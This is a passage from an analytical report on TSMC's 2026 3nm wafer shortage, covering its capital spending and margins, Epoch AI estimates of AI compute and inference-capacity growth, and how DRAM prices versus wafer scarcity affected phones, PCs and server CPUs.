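If two years of investment produced no additional sales, TSMC's gross margin would still be above 56%, the minimum it aims for over a whole business cycle. If revenue also fell by 20%, TSMC would miss that target but remain very profitable by the standards of most manufacturers. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because buildings last longer than five years and TSMC would buy fewer materials if sales fell. However, it leaves out the costs of starting up and staffing the new plants, and a third year of heavy spending would reduce the margin further.

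TSMC is also paying for the expansion out of its own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in about NT$2.4 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion on factories and equipment. It can therefore survive a bad forecast more easily than a company that borrowed to build.

TSMC's dependence on a few customers is a greater weakness. Fontanelli said in July that its five largest customers were becoming more important to it than ever. Wei was not worried and pointed to the many new companies in AI. That is only partly reassuring, because new AI companies would probably cut their orders at the same time as the old ones. The phone makers that used to fill TSMC's lines would have moved to newer processes by 2029 and may not want 3nm wafers again.

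After the July call, Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* (2026) argued that the high spending expected from the largest cloud companies justified TSMC's bigger budget. That is reasonable, but it assumes the cloud companies will spend as much as expected, which investors came to doubt in the autumn.

TSMC's 2027 budget will show whether it shares those doubts. Huang promised in July that spending over the next three years would be even further above the $101 billion of the previous three, but in October TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for 2027. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If TSMC keeps spending about 35% of its revenue, as in 2026, a $90 billion budget would require revenue of about $257 billion, 46% more than in 2026. The average forecast of $75 billion would require revenue growth of only 22%.

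## Effects on AI computing and on phones and computers

AI computing power kept growing quickly during the shortage. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Expensive memory seems to have hurt phone and PC makers far more in 2026 than the scarcity of 3nm wafers did.

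Juniewicz and You work for Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales because most designers don't publish them. Its *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

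The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom. Epoch has the most confidence in its figures for Nvidia and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because an estimate that is always 20% too high still gives the right growth rate. The database counts chips that customers have received, but some may go unused for months before they are put to work in a data centre.

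### More computing power from each wafer

Computing power can grow faster than wafer supply because newer chips get more work out of each wafer:

$$\text{growth in computing power} = \text{growth in wafers} \times \text{growth in computing power per wafer}$$

TSMC expected 11-fold growth in its wafers for AI accelerators from 2022 to 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, computing power per wafer must have grown about 1.4-fold a year. This is a rough estimate because the figures for wafers and total computing power cover different periods.

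A GPU can be much faster than its predecessor without providing much more computing power per wafer. Epoch's figures imply that a Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, but it has two full-sized dies and the H100 has one. Both use TSMC's 5nm family, so a Blackwell wafer provides only about 25% more computing power. Rubin should bring a larger gain per wafer, since 3nm fits more transistors into dies of the same size. Better yields also increase the computing power from each wafer, even when the design stays the same.

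Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and that their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful.

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of spending and performance per dollar for each quarter. Adding up its figures gives:

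| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Total performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

Growth in buyers' computing power came mainly from higher spending in 2024 and mainly from better chips in 2025, as Blackwell replaced the H100. The first row is somewhat too high because Epoch's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Growth in the second row may also look faster than it would if measured in 8-bit operations, because the measure used here seems to count the faster 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest Blackwell GPUs.

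### Why growth slowed after 2023

The slowdown began in 2024, when most accelerators still used the 5nm family, so the 3nm shortage of 2026 can't have caused it. Growth in 2023 was also unusually fast because the market was small and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for H100s. The amount of computing performance sold still kept rising. Valued at the H100's 2025 price, it went from about $14 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $50 billion in the same quarter of 2024 and $140 billion in that of 2025.

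Other parts of the supply chain were more constrained than wafers for much of this time. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of that year's HBM. TSMC does much of the packaging, so it is partly responsible for the packaging bottleneck, but it doesn't make HBM.

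American export controls on sales to China had a smaller effect. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. But the H20 was so slow for its price that it provided only about 2% of the computing performance sold in the first quarter.

Money and electricity may matter more from now on. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep raising their orders.

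Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Juniewicz and You found that the change was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. Its sales up to then were mostly Blackwells, made on a 4nm process, so Epoch's data don't yet show much about the effect of the 3nm shortage. The TPU v7 was already on 3nm, and TPU computing power doubled in one quarter in the middle of the shortage, so a large customer that had arranged capacity in advance could still grow very fast. Sales data can't show how many more chips customers would have bought if TSMC had been able to make them.

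### Capacity for AI agents

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li (2026) in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Both figures compare all the chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Epoch expects the growth in agent capacity to slow.

The difference arises because a chip running a finished model often has to wait for data from its memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs can read 576 terabytes per second, so it needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read the whole model once. It has to do this for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates.

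One reading can serve many users at the same time, but each user adds some arithmetic and some extra data to read. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time in milliseconds to serve $B$ users together is about

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

The first term is the time spent on arithmetic, and the second is the time spent reading from memory. The rack can do both at once, so the slower one sets the total time. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the reading takes 919. Doubling the memory speed would therefore nearly double the rack's output, even with no increase in arithmetic speed. Above about 870 users, faster memory would no longer help. Real racks fall well short of these ideal speeds.

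A count of 8-bit operations misses such gains, so Li (2026) built an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Newer chips improved faster on this index than on arithmetic alone, so each unit of 8-bit computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These gains require few extra 3nm wafers, but they do require HBM.

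Demand may still be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It estimated that the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. If the highest estimate of demand is right and all requests are short, demand would overtake the supply from Blackwells after about 18 months, in mid-2027. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about two years. For the very long requests that agents make, capacity may already have been insufficient.

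These ranges are too wide to show when a shortage begins. Epoch doesn't know how large the models behind today's demand are, and a company that runs short of computing power can move users to smaller ones. Much of the growth in tokens may also come from uses that take little computing power, such as summaries of search results.

### Signs of scarcity for AI companies

The rise in Hopper rental prices that Chiam and colleagues reported in March is better evidence, because it reflects what customers were paying. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. By then Nvidia's newest Blackwell GPU, the GB300, offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar. A customer who could freely buy GB300s would pay only about $11,000 for an H100, and even less after counting electricity. Rents rose anyway, so many customers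 must have been unable to get newer chips soon enough.

However, they were short of installed computers. Delays in building data centres or supplying power raise the rent of old GPUs, just as a lack of 3nm wafers does.

The same problem affects the remarks that Thompson collected in January from executives at the big cloud companies, who could not meet demand for their AI services. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still said that demand exceeded supply and that leaders at most major AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. An executive who says this also reassures investors that the company's spending will pay off. But cloud companies would probably not have told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck if they had chips sitting idle for lack of power.

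The leading AI developers still expanded. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its computing bill is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Both bills are growing faster than the amount of computing power sold worldwide. Unless the two companies are paying much higher prices, they must be getting a growing share of the world's AI chips, leaving a smaller share for everyone else. That fits with the trouble Chiam and colleagues had finding a cluster to rent in March.

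### Phones

Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10–15% in 2026. TSMC's revenue from phone chips averaged about $9.3 billion a quarter in the first three quarters of that year, around 5% more than in 2025. Revenue could have risen even if people bought fewer phones, because TSMC raised its prices, the first 2nm phone processors cost more than their predecessors, and phone makers may have dropped cheap models while selling just as many expensive ones. But the increase makes it hard to blame a fall in shipments on a lack of TSMC wafers.

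The number of phones that use 3nm is also evidence against it. The 437,000 3nm wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use in 2026 would make about 250 million processors, given the die size and yield assumed earlier, for a market of more than a billion phones a year. A 10% fall in that market is more than 100 million phones, so the 3nm shortage could have caused it alone only if phone makers had lost about two-fifths of those processors. TSMC's phone revenue shows no sign of a loss that large.

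Higher memory prices raise the cost of every phone. A phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM has 96 gigabits, so each increase of 10 cents per gigabit adds almost $10 to its cost. The 15% increase that TSMC reportedly planned for 3nm wafers would add about $6 to the cost of a processor. Moving a processor of the same size to 2nm might add $14, if a wafer costs $30,000 instead of $22,000. An increase of 6 cents per gigabit in the price of DRAM costs a phone maker as much as the 3nm increase, and an increase of 15 cents costs as much as the move to 2nm. By the autumn, ordinary DRAM probably sold for more than 50 cents per gigabit.

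The two causes should also hurt different phones. A shortage of 3nm wafers mainly affects expensive models, because cheap ones use older processes. Expensive memory hurts cheap phones most, because their buyers are least willing to pay more and their makers earn little on each one. In October, TSMC said price-sensitive markets were weak, which fits the memory explanation much better.

By then, some of the most expensive phones used the new 2nm processors and so avoided the 3nm shortage. Chiam and colleagues forecast that in 2027 AI chips would take most of the 3nm wafers still going to other products, which could make the shortage a bigger problem for phones. The phones most at risk are those one step below the most expensive, whose makers want 3nm processors but can't afford 2nm ones.

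### Personal computers and servers

Expensive memory also raises costs for PC makers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of DRAM costs about $13 more to make for every 10-cent rise in the price per gigabit, and one with 32 gigabytes costs about $26 more. It is harder to check for a shortage of processors, because TSMC reports PC chips together with AI chips and because PC makers stocked up early, so their orders in the first half of 2026 probably overstated how many computers people were buying.

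There is clear evidence of a server CPU shortage. ABI Research, a consultancy, reports that Intel told customers its server CPU capacity was essentially sold out for 2026. Revenue in Intel's data-centre and AI division rose 22% in the first quarter from a year earlier, to $5.1 billion. Intel attributed the shortage to AI agents, which need CPUs to run programs and handle data between calls to a model. TSMC's full production lines were not the main cause, because Intel makes most of its server processors in its own factories.

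Intel's shortage can still make TSMC's worse. A cloud company that can't get enough Intel CPUs may buy AMD's or design its own, and TSMC makes most of those. Intel also makes PC processors in its own factories. If it moves production lines from laptop chips to more profitable server chips, PC makers could run short of processors even if none of their designs use TSMC's 3nm process.
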